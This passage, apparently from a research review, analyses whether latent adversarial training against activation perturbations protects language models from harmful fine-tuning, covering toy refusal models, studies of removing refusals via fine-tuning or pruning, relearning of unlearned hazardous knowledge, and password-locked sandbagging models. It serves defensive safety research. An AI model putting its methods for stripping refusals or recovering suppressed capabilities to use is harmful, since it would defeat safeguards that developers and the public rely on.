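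*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at the first five token positions of general text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that such differences appear even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Adding a scaled-up version of them steers the model towards the subject of its fine-tuning. The differences on unrelated text matter because the premise covers every prompt, not just those that resemble the training data. But differences that point in opposite directions on different prompts cancel in the average, so the average can be much shorter than the typical drift.

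Studies that track a single direction have a similar limitation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defined an "alignment direction" as the average difference between the activations of Qwen2.5's base and chat versions. It measured how far fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations along this direction, and interpreted the results as evidence that such training erodes alignment. Total drift is at least as large as movement along one direction and may be much larger. Cosine distances, averages and single-direction measurements could therefore show that drift exceeds ε, but small values would not show that it stays within ε.

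Activations can leave the trained radius even if their drift slows during fine-tuning, because the total distance moved can keep growing. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) measured the cosine distance between a model's activations at successive checkpoints, 50 training steps apart, and found that it declined as fine-tuning continued. But if four successive intervals move an activation by 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 in the same direction, it has moved by 2.08 and left a ball of radius 2 around its starting point.

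The measured size of an activation shift also depends on which tokens are measured. Wang and colleagues analysed only the last 20 tokens of each passage because their LoRA sometimes produced unusually long shifts on very early tokens. Measuring only the last token, as Mou and colleagues did in their refusal-training experiment, would miss these spikes.

A researcher could test this directly by starting with a LAT-trained model whose ε is known at each defended layer. At regular checkpoints during harmful fine-tuning, they would record the model's activations on a varied set of prompts. For each stretch between defended layers, they would run these activations through both the original and the fine-tuned layers, then divide the length of the difference between the two outputs by ε. A ratio above 1 on any prompt would show that fine-tuning had moved activations beyond the trained radius, though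 the model might still be safe there. If harmful answers increased on prompts where every ratio stayed below 1, something else would have to be the cause, such as changes after the last defended layer, effects at unperturbed token positions, or damaging perturbations that LAT training had not found.

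## How fine-tuning can change what the model does with the same activations

Even if activations at a defended layer did not drift at all during a harmful fine-tuning run, the argument for transfer would also require that the downstream layers keep their old weights and that LAT perturbed every token position where a change could affect the output. LAT trains the downstream layers, g(·; θ), to handle a ball of activations, but after fine-tuning the same activations go into g(·; θ′).

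### A refusal lost without any drift

A model small enough to work through by hand can fail in this way. Its activation h is a pair of numbers, and its only downstream layer computes a refusal score s = w·h. The model refuses when s is positive and complies otherwise. With w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 0), the score is 3. Adding a perturbation δ to h changes the score by w·δ, which is at most ‖δ‖ in absolute value because w has length 1, so the model refuses under every δ shorter than 3.

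An attacker now trains w towards compliance and leaves alone everything that produces h. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + eˢ), which shrinks as the score becomes more negative. Its gradient with respect to w is σ(s)·h, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so each step at learning rate η lowers the score by

η · σ(s) · ‖h‖²

With η = 0.1, the score falls from 3 to 2.14, 1.34, 0.62, 0.04 and −0.42 over five steps. The model then complies, although its activation is still (3, 0). The drift is therefore zero, which is within any ε a developer could have chosen.

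The result changes with the lengths of h and w:

| Activation h | Weights w | Safe radius | Steps until the model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 63 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| (6, 0) | (1, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 3 | 8 |

In the first three rows, the models that tolerate larger activation perturbations lose their refusals sooner. Doubling h doubles the score and the safe radius, but it quadruples the factor ‖h‖² in each training step. If we treat the steps as continuous, a model with w = (1, 0) and safe radius R lasts for about

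(R + 1 − e⁻ᴿ) / (ηR²)

steps. For large R this is close to 1/(ηR), so doubling the radius roughly halves the attacker's work. In the last row, doubling w costs the attacker three more steps and leaves the radius where it was.

The smallest δ that brings the score to zero has length s/‖w‖, and the smallest change to w that does so has length s/‖h‖. When w and h point the same way, s = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖, so δ must be as long as h, and the change to w must be as long as w. LAT could meet its objective here by training the earlier layers to produce a longer h, which would not increase the weight change an attacker needs.

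The toy model trains one layer on one prompt, whereas real fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too and causes drift. It also has no normalisation. If each model rescaled every activation to length 3 before multiplying by w, much as Llama-3-8B does, the first three models would all comply after five steps, but their safe radii would still be 0.3, 3 and 6.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps when gradients are larger, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels this out by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If every step moved the first weight by 0.1, the score would reach zero after ten steps in each of the first three rows. So the toy model shows that the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't predict that LAT makes language models easier to fine-tune.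 With normalisation or a different optimiser, a twentyfold increase in the safe radius in the model still gives no protection against fine-tuning.

### What "routing around" a defended layer can mean

The whole residual stream passes through each layer of a transformer, so everything that later layers receive about the prompt has been in the stream at the defended layer. Researchers sometimes say that fine-tuning bypasses or routes around a safety mechanism, but nothing can literally skip the defended layer. Fine-tuning can get round the defence in three other ways.

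Later layers can begin to use directions that they used to ignore. Let h = (3, 2) and w = (1, 0), so that the second number in the activation has no effect on the score. If we freeze the first weight and train only the second, then after ten steps the second weight is −1.55 and the score is 3 − 3.09 = −0.09. The first weight, which was responsible for the refusal, still contributes 3, but the second now contributes −3.09. The attack takes three steps when both weights are trained, so freezing the first weight slows the attack but doesn't stop it. LAT would have included perturbations along the second direction, but these could not affect the score while the second weight was zero, so training against them would have taught the model nothing.

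Fine-tuning can also shift activations at token positions that LAT never perturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt. The last position of the prompt produces the first token of the answer, so LAT covers that token directly if the developer counts the template tokens that close the user's turn as part of the prompt. Positions within the answer produce every later token. A weight update shifts activations by different amounts at different positions, so the shift can be small on the prompt and large on the answer. The model might then begin with a refusal but still give the harmful answer.

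Third, fine-tuning can build the behaviour after the last defended layer. If that is layer 30 of 32, fine-tuning can still change the last two layers and the final matrix. That may be enough, since more than half of the model's answers were still harmful when Lu and colleagues penalised drift at layer 30.

A swap test could separate these effects from drift. A researcher would feed the original model's activations at a defended layer into the fine-tuned downstream layers, g(f(x; θ); θ′), and the fine-tuned model's activations into the original downstream layers, g(f(x; θ′); θ). If the first combination complies with a harmful request, the downstream changes are enough to remove the refusal without any drift at that layer. If the second complies, drift is enough. Both might comply, or neither might if the attack needs both changes together. The researcher would have to swap activations at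 every position, including those in the answer, and repeat the swap for each new token.

Whether training changes the activations or the readout depends partly on what it is free to change. In the toy model, the activation stays fixed and the readout changes. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes the reverse, with a training signal that came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects harmful content from activations. When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the activations across its decision boundary, but the model's text remained largely harmful, and a new linear classifier could still have found the harmful feature in the activations.

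### Small changes on top of existing capabilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour without rebuilding most of its processing, which makes large drift easier to avoid. They studied small transformers that they had built or trained to have known capabilities. In one experiment, they pretrained a model mostly to count how often the letter a appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1.

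That appears to be roughly what it learned. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy on b's. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a "wrapper" and often found it in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes damaged the original capability, so the wrapper account doesn't cover every case.

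Another experiment used language models trained on simple children's stories. Models pretrained on stories with plot twists were fine-tuned to stop writing twists. One version of this fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Thirty steps of training on twists then raised the share to 56% in the model pretrained on twists and 31% in the control. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%. The model pretrained on twists seems to have kept much of its ability to write them, which let it relearn much faster at first.

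This matters for LAT because refusal training may itself be a wrapper over a harmful capability, in which case an attacker has little to undo. Harmful fine-tuning may also add its own wrapper downstream of a defended layer, and activations at that layer would then hardly need to change. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the wrapper results as a reason for trying LAT, which they hoped would change models more deeply. Jain and colleagues did not study LAT-trained models, so their experiments can't show whether LAT does this.

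*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identifies individual neurons whose activations differ between contrasting sets of prompts, then changes those activations. In chat models with safety training, this altered refusals. The same procedure found neurons with comparable differences in their base models, but changing them had no effect on refusals and mostly shifted the content of the answers. Safety training thus seems to change how later layers use differences that were already there. Further fine-tuning could presumably undo that change.

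### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer might try to protect it by freezing those weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, first looked for such a set in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used the score |W · ∂L/∂W| to estimate how much the loss would change if they set each weight W to zero, then selected weights that scored highly on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the model's weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

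They then froze increasing shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
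| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the loss of refusals with 10 examples, but reduced it by only five points with 100. Freezing the first weight in the toy model similarly delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

Wei and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways in the model, but other explanations also fit the results. When they froze two-thirds of the model, more than two billion weights could still change. Frozen weights also produce different outputs if trainable weights in earlier layers change their inputs. Because the experiment did not measure activations, it can't distinguish activation drift from downstream changes. It does show that a model can stop refusing even when the weights its refusals most depend on stay fixed.

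### Two attacks with different mechanisms

Fine-tuning attacks don't all disable refusal in the same way, so studying one may not be enough to defend against the others. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, each using ten training examples. One trained the model on harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other, an identity-shifting attack, trained it to take on a new identity. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

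Leong and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the original model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using activations at the last token. They then applied the probes to the attacked models. After the attack with harmful examples, the probes still worked well in the middle layers but became much less accurate beyond layer 19. After the identity-shifting attack, their accuracy closely matched that on the original model at every layer.

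The two attacks also caused different amounts of drift. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved activations much further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The identity-shifting attack moved activations on both kinds of prompt about as far as the first attack did on harmless prompts. Yet both attacks made the model about equally harmful, which is hard to explain if drift alone determines harm. The experiment did not compare drift with a trained radius, so either attack could have left an ε-ball or stayed inside it.

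The attacks were more alike near the output. In both, the last layer's feed-forward step contributed most to the change in the answer's first token. It raised the scores of words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here", and changed the scores of words like "Sorry" much less. Attention in layers after the 23rd also favoured compliant openings. These increases outweighed the refusal signal from earlier layers, much as the second weight does in the toy model.

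The change in the last layer looks like the third way of getting round a defence, because that layer comes after all four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed. But Leong and colleagues measured what the last layer adds to the residual stream, which depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so part of the change could have begun much earlier. Only something like the swap test would show how much came from new weights near the output.

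They also supplied the opening of a refusal, up to 50 tokens long, and let the attacked models continue. Even with the longest openings, the models still produced unsafe text about half as often as with no refusal supplied. The identity-shifting attack did more damage in this test than the other attack. Fifty tokens of refusal should make further refusal very likely, so the failure must involve computation at answer positions, which the LAT search leaves unperturbed. However, the attacked models had not undergone LAT, and LAT-trained models might continue refusals more reliably.

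### Recognising harm without refusing

Later work supports the idea that a fine-tuned model can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that models represent harmfulness most clearly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests it accepted.

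To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions play different roles, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed.

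This is consistent with a change in how the model uses the signal, but the activations could still have moved far in other directions, including the refusal direction. *RefusalGuard* reports that fine-tuning systematically shifts and distorts the representations that refusal depends on, so a single attack may well violate several of the premises.

A stable harmfulness signal may also reflect less understanding than it seems to. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models and confirmed that the signal at the end of the instruction is largely independent of whether the model refuses. But on reworded prompts, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked the prompts by harmfulness better than Zhao and colleagues' original monitor in every model. If the signal mostly tracks a prompt's wording, we should expect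 it to survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't change the prompt.

### Where refusal forms

How much an attacker can achieve in the layers after a defended layer depends on where the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. Several studies from 2026 place this step in the middle or late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that attention in early layers does most to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while feed-forward steps in late layers add most of the evidence for refusing. *HARC* (2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were most closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28.

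*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing refusal-related weights from a narrow band of layers, roughly between the middle third and the upper half of the network, damaged refusal about as much as removing them from every layer. The ability to write harmful answers was spread through much more of the model, with no comparable band. An attacker who wants compliance may therefore need to change much less of the model than a developer who wants to remove the harmful ability.

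*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that adapt the amount of computation to each token, and it gives an example of a downstream change reversing a refusal. A probe at layer 16 could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but changing how a later layer was run could still turn a safe refusal into a harmful answer. Under the strictest criterion, this happened for six combinations of prompt and layer, which shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

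Of the mechanistic studies discussed here, only the one by Abbas and colleagues examined a LAT-trained model. They perturbed layer 4 during training, then looked for the layer where removing the refusal direction did most to stop refusals. This was layer 14 in the LAT model, the standard model and the model with embedding training, so LAT had not moved refusal to a different depth. Fine-tuning could change all ten layers between the perturbed layer and layer 14, but Abbas and colleagues tested the finished model only with ablation, not fine-tuning.

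When LAT perturbs several layers, a change to refusal in the middle of the network counts as a perturbation at the next defended layer. So for LAT at four layers, the studies that locate refusal in the middle of the network matter less than the changes Leong and colleagues found in the last layer.

### Refusal re-formed along other neurons

Fine-tuning can also move refusal from one set of components to another. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits, the sets of components that account for a model's refusals, as the Llama-3-8B base model went through safety training. The same version of the model could have more than one such circuit. After several rounds of training, the new circuit's similarity to the base model's was only about 0.60.

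Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately forced such a move in *Moving the Safety Barrier*. They identified neurons much more active on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, switched them off, and collected prompts where the model then stopped refusing. They used these failures to train the model to prefer refusals while freezing the weights tied to the original neurons, so training had to build refusal out of other parts of the network.

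The result was much harder to disable by switching off neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the main safety neurons made the original model comply with 279 of 313 harmful prompts, but the retrained model complied with only 26, even though the attack located its safety neurons afresh. To check that new neurons had taken over, Li and colleagues switched off the same original neurons in two versions of a vision-language model, then also switched off neurons whose activity had jumped:

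| Neurons switched off | Base model complies | Retrained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety neurons | 209 of 313 | 81 of 313 |
| Those and the neurons whose activity jumped | 253 of 313 | 169 of 313 |

The second step added 44 failures in the base model and 88 in the retrained one. The additional neurons therefore contributed more to refusal after retraining, although 144 prompts still didn't succeed with both groups switched off.

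Li and colleagues built this as a defence and used the harmful prompts that accompany Sheshadri and colleagues' work, but they did not test LAT-trained models or harmful fine-tuning. Their results show that training can build a behaviour elsewhere in the model when its usual neurons are unavailable. This suggests, but does not show, that an attacker's training could do the same for compliance.

Spreading refusal over more neurons also doesn't necessarily make it harder to train away. If the toy model has a second refusal route, with w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 3), its score is 6. Setting either entry of h to zero leaves a score of 3, so the model still refuses. The safe radius rises from 3 to 4.24. Yet gradient descent at the same learning rate removes the refusal in four steps instead of five, because every step weakens both routes.

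## Models measured under both kinds of attack

To test whether robustness to activation perturbations carries over to fine-tuning, researchers have to attack the same model, or at least models trained by the same method, with both, but few have done so.

We can test whether robustness to bounded activation perturbations implies robustness to fine-tuning only on a model that withstands activation attacks. A weak search for harmful perturbations can make a model look more robust than it is.

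Most of the relevant experiments concern unlearning, where a developer trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge and an attacker then tries to recover it. They measure the knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25. A low score suggests the unlearning worked, and a rise after an attack suggests the attack recovered some of the knowledge.

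### Relearning from two examples

In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using two methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign low probability to text on the hazardous topic. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to replace its activations on such text with a random vector at one layer, and to keep its activations on other text unchanged. The researchers ran each method with and without LAT, which here searched for perturbations that helped the model predict the hazardous text.

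They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on the same two examples of hazardous text for up to 20 steps, and kept the highest score from steps 5, 10 and 20. Their summary measure is the share of the lost performance that came back:

(score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap for models without LAT and 59.9% for models with it. Activation robustness therefore seems to transfer partly to fine-tuning robustness, although relearning with just two examples undid more than half of the unlearning in both cases.

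The measure depends on where a model starts, however. If fine-tuning raises the score by r from a starting point s, and the original score is o, the share is r/(o − s). A lower s gives a smaller share even when r stays the same. This matters in two of the comparisons, where the original scores were 0.625 for biology and 0.432 for cybersecurity:

| | After unlearning | After relearning | Rise | Share of gap closed |
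|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology, without LAT | 0.374 | 0.630 | 0.256 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent, biology, with LAT | 0.269 | 0.554 | 0.285 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity, without LAT | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.066 | 45% |
| RMU, cybersecurity, with LAT | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 35% |

For RMU on cybersecurity, relearning raised the score by 6.6 points with or without LAT, so the LAT model, which started 4 points lower, also ended 4 points lower. For gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model gained slightly more than the model without LAT, which had returned to its original score and had little room to gain more. In both cases, LAT made the unlearning more thorough and some of that advantage survived relearning, but LAT did not reduce the number of points the attacker regained.

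The rise is also an imperfect measure of resistance. Scores rarely fall far below 0.25, the level expected from guessing, so two models that score near 0.25 may have suppressed the knowledge to different depths. The scores are noisy averages over three runs. After relearning, RMU scored 0.503 on biology without LAT and 0.430 with it, but the standard errors were 0.058 and 0.074, so chance could easily explain the difference.

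### Eleven attacks on the same models

Che and colleagues tested far more attacks on each model, using eleven on each of 65 models. They made 64 of the models by using eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions per method at different stages of training. Other researchers had released the remaining model. Five of the attacks changed the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings, perturbing its activations at layer 5, deleting 15% of its weights, fine-tuning it on harmless general text, fine-tuning it on biology papers with LoRA, or fine-tuning all its weights on biology papers.

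The activation attack was limited to an L2 ball, as in LAT, but it had to use the same perturbation for every question. This makes it weaker than the attack in LAT, which can use a different δ for each example.

The table shows the version of each method with the best balance between unlearning and general ability. It leaves out TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
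|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Gradient difference, a method related to gradient ascent, left the model barely fluent. ELM trains a model to write like someone unfamiliar with the topic, and PB&J applies learned projections to the activations.

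The best input attack raised the circuit-broken model's score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40, almost to the original level. The tampering column includes activation attacks, but fine-tuning alone recovered more than 30 points against every method that had kept the model useful.

Fine-tuning for a single gradient step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues describe a limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the worst-case scores may come from these larger runs.

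### Why LAT helped in only one of the two studies

RMU with LAT scored lower than RMU alone after relearning in the 2024 study, but higher after tampering in the 2025 study. Much of this conflict disappears when we compare how much scores rose instead of where they ended. Che and colleagues' best attack raised the score by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT, so LAT again made almost no difference to the attacker's gain.

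LAT made unlearning more thorough in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, but in Che and colleagues' experiment the model with LAT kept more of the knowledge before any attack, scoring 0.32 compared with 0.26 for the model without it. Tampering therefore closed 84% of the gap for the LAT model and 70% for the other, the reverse of the earlier order.

It isn't clear why LAT made unlearning worse in the later study. That study used a different base model. Che and colleagues list the same learning rate, layers and loss weights for RMU with and without LAT, and they don't list a perturbation radius. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT's results depended heavily on the data, layers and perturbation size, so the later study may have used unsuitable settings.

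Attack strength could also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues trained repeatedly on one small batch, whereas Che and colleagues took the strongest result from a set of attacks, nine of which were fine-tuning runs. If LAT only slows the early part of an attack, its benefit will show up only under weak attacks. Consistent with this, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that relearning with 100 samples and 50 steps almost completely reversed RMU-type unlearning, including the version with LAT.

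Che and colleagues' comparison is also a poor test of whether robustness carries over to fine-tuning, because LAT hardly improved robustness to prompts in their experiment. The best input attack raised the score by 8 points without LAT and by 7 with it.

### What three components explain

The pattern across all 65 models in the same study is better evidence. Che and colleagues arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and the rise in WMDP score in each cell. They subtracted each column's average from its entries, then multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, which is high when a model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its general ability. They then used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of attacks. The first combination captures the most variation between models, and each later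 one captures the most of what remains.

The first three of these combinations, called components, account for 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but it doesn't mean that resistance to one attack predicts resistance to another. Suppose nine of the attacks each raise a model's score by the same amount u, the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers raise it by v, and u and v are unrelated across models. Two components would then explain all of the variation, but knowing u would not help predict v.

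The real results lean in this direction, since the first component appears to separate harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. Input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with input attacks. Embedding and activation attacks, however, tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks. LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than activation attacks resembled input attacks.

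An activation attack is therefore a reasonable substitute for an undiscovered jailbreak, a use close to LAT's original purpose, but a much worse substitute for harmful fine-tuning.

If neither kind of fine-tuning restores much of a model's knowledge, prompts probably won't either. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. It also did at least as well as a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. But resistance to prompts doesn't show that a model will resist fine-tuning. On the representation noising model, the best input attack gained only 1 point, while tampering gained 36.

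Across the seven defended models in the table, the correlation between the rise under input attacks and the rise under tampering is about 0.3, but it falls to −0.6 when ELM is excluded. Seven models are too few to establish a relationship, and there is no sign of a reliable one in these results.

The 65 models are also not independent, because most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. A version saved early has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much. This alone makes the attacks' results look correlated. Weighting the models by their unlearning scores reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

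### The LAT model trained to refuse

Che and colleagues ran a similar set of attacks on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this time to make them comply with harmful requests. One was the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which resists most jailbreaks better than the original Llama model. Another was its control, which had refusal training but no LAT. The harmful fine-tuning used 16 or 64 examples and ran for 2 to 16 steps.

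In all eight models with safety training, including the LAT model, the stronger of LoRA and full fine-tuning increased harmful compliance more than the strongest of the five input attacks did. This was not true of the ninth model, which its developer had trained to comply with any request.

This result is close to a direct counterexample for the LAT model. The fine-tuning examples were harmful requests and answers from Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, held out from training, so the attack did not depend on an unfamiliar kind of harm. LAT could still have made the attack somewhat less effective than it was on the control, so the result doesn't show that LAT was useless against fine-tuning.

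Three components explained 96% of the variation in this experiment, but nine models can vary along at most eight independent components, which makes the high percentage less impressive. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks here, and they caution that nine models are too few for strong conclusions.

### Activation attacks and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning

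*Deep Ignorance* provides a clearer contrast, because a defence that did comparatively well under activation attacks did badly under fine-tuning. The study compares training methods that suppress knowledge with a method that keeps a model from acquiring it. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the complete dataset and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. The filters used a list of keywords, and one version added a classifier that restored some documents the keywords had wrongly flagged. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training. The researchers then applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT.

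Their activation attack added perturbations at five layers and optimised them for 64 steps to make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly. As in Che and colleagues' attack, the same perturbations had to work on every question. But the attack set no explicit bound on their norm, so only the number and size of the steps limited how large they could grow. Only one of the five layers was among the six that LAT had perturbed, so the attack also tested layers where the model had not trained against perturbations.

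On multiple-choice questions, the model with circuit breaking and LAT withstood this attack better than the filtered models did, but the filtered models withstood fine-tuning best. The researchers fine-tuned each model on papers related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two runs with LoRA and two that updated all the weights. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

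The contrast was even sharper when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles on general subjects with the same settings. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores did not change. These articles teach a model little about biological threats, so most of the knowledge that returned must have already been in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for RMU, where fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability.

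The reversal depends on how one measures knowledge. On the full biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so an attack could raise a model's score by teaching it to exploit such patterns. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. There, the filtered models did better than circuit breaking with LAT under both activation attacks and fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the activation attack had partly taught the filtered models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The same problem could affect Che and colleagues' activation attack, which they also optimised on multiple-choice questions.

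Data filtering helps explain how the two kinds of robustness can be correlated without either causing the other. If a model never learned a fact, perturbations can't easily bring it out, and fine-tuning has to teach it from scratch. Both kinds of robustness then come from the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking and LAT can make knowledge hard to reach without removing it, which may protect against perturbations but not further training.

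The filtered models could still use an answer when it appeared in a passage in the prompt, whereas models with circuit breaking generally could not. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also improved resistance to activation attacks. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer. Moreover, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on, so a determined attacker could train on far more.

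### Attackers who search for better settings

A defence can appear to resist fine-tuning because the attacker used poor settings. Hossain and colleagues guard against this by trying 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model, with up to 1,024 steps and 1,350 examples. They keep the most harmful result among those that preserve the model's general ability.

Four of the tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had defences that work on activations. One had undergone LAT, another circuit breaking, and a third Yu and colleagues' method, which ablates the refusal direction during training. The fourth used contrastive representation learning (CRL), which pulls the activations for different harmful prompts close together so that the model can't easily give detailed answers. After malicious tampering, the four models refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests on average, compared with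 10% for the undefended model.

CRL had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model, and its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It gave some protection against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence.

Hossain and colleagues also implemented CRL, a defence designed against prompt attacks, so its effects on prompt attacks and fine-tuning can be compared. When they checked their version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based prompt attack, from 15% to 5%. It gave almost no protection against malicious tampering, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B models with CRL scored within 0.04 of the undefended ones.

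Targeted Vaccine trains on activation perturbations specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning, but how well it works depends heavily on the test settings. In a replication of one of its original tests on Llama-2-7B, with 10% harmful data, only 7% of answers were harmful, less than its developers had reported. But when Hossain and colleagues applied it to Llama-3 models and searched for strong attacks, the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The defence had also cut the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from around 0.4 to below 0.1 before any attack. The original Vaccine also gave little protection when Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, Vaccine and five other defences all ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness.

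In this benchmark, Hossain and colleagues searched for good fine-tuning settings but ran their embedding attack with a single configuration, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. The embedding attack had fairly mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even undefended ones. Schwinn and Geisler's results suggest that a better search could make it much stronger. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these defences fail under fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the models were robust to activation attacks.

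### A circuit-broken model that resisted fine-tuning

A result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) appears to contradict these findings. Le, Tan and Williams-King studied "password-locked" models, which answer multiple-choice questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. They tried to restore the hidden ability without the password.

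Their main attack changes activations. They find the direction v that separates a layer's activations with the password from those without it, and then set the component along v to t, its average value with the password:

h′ = h − (v · h)v + tv

With t = 0, this is the same operation that removes the refusal direction. On eleven locked models, the attack recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%.

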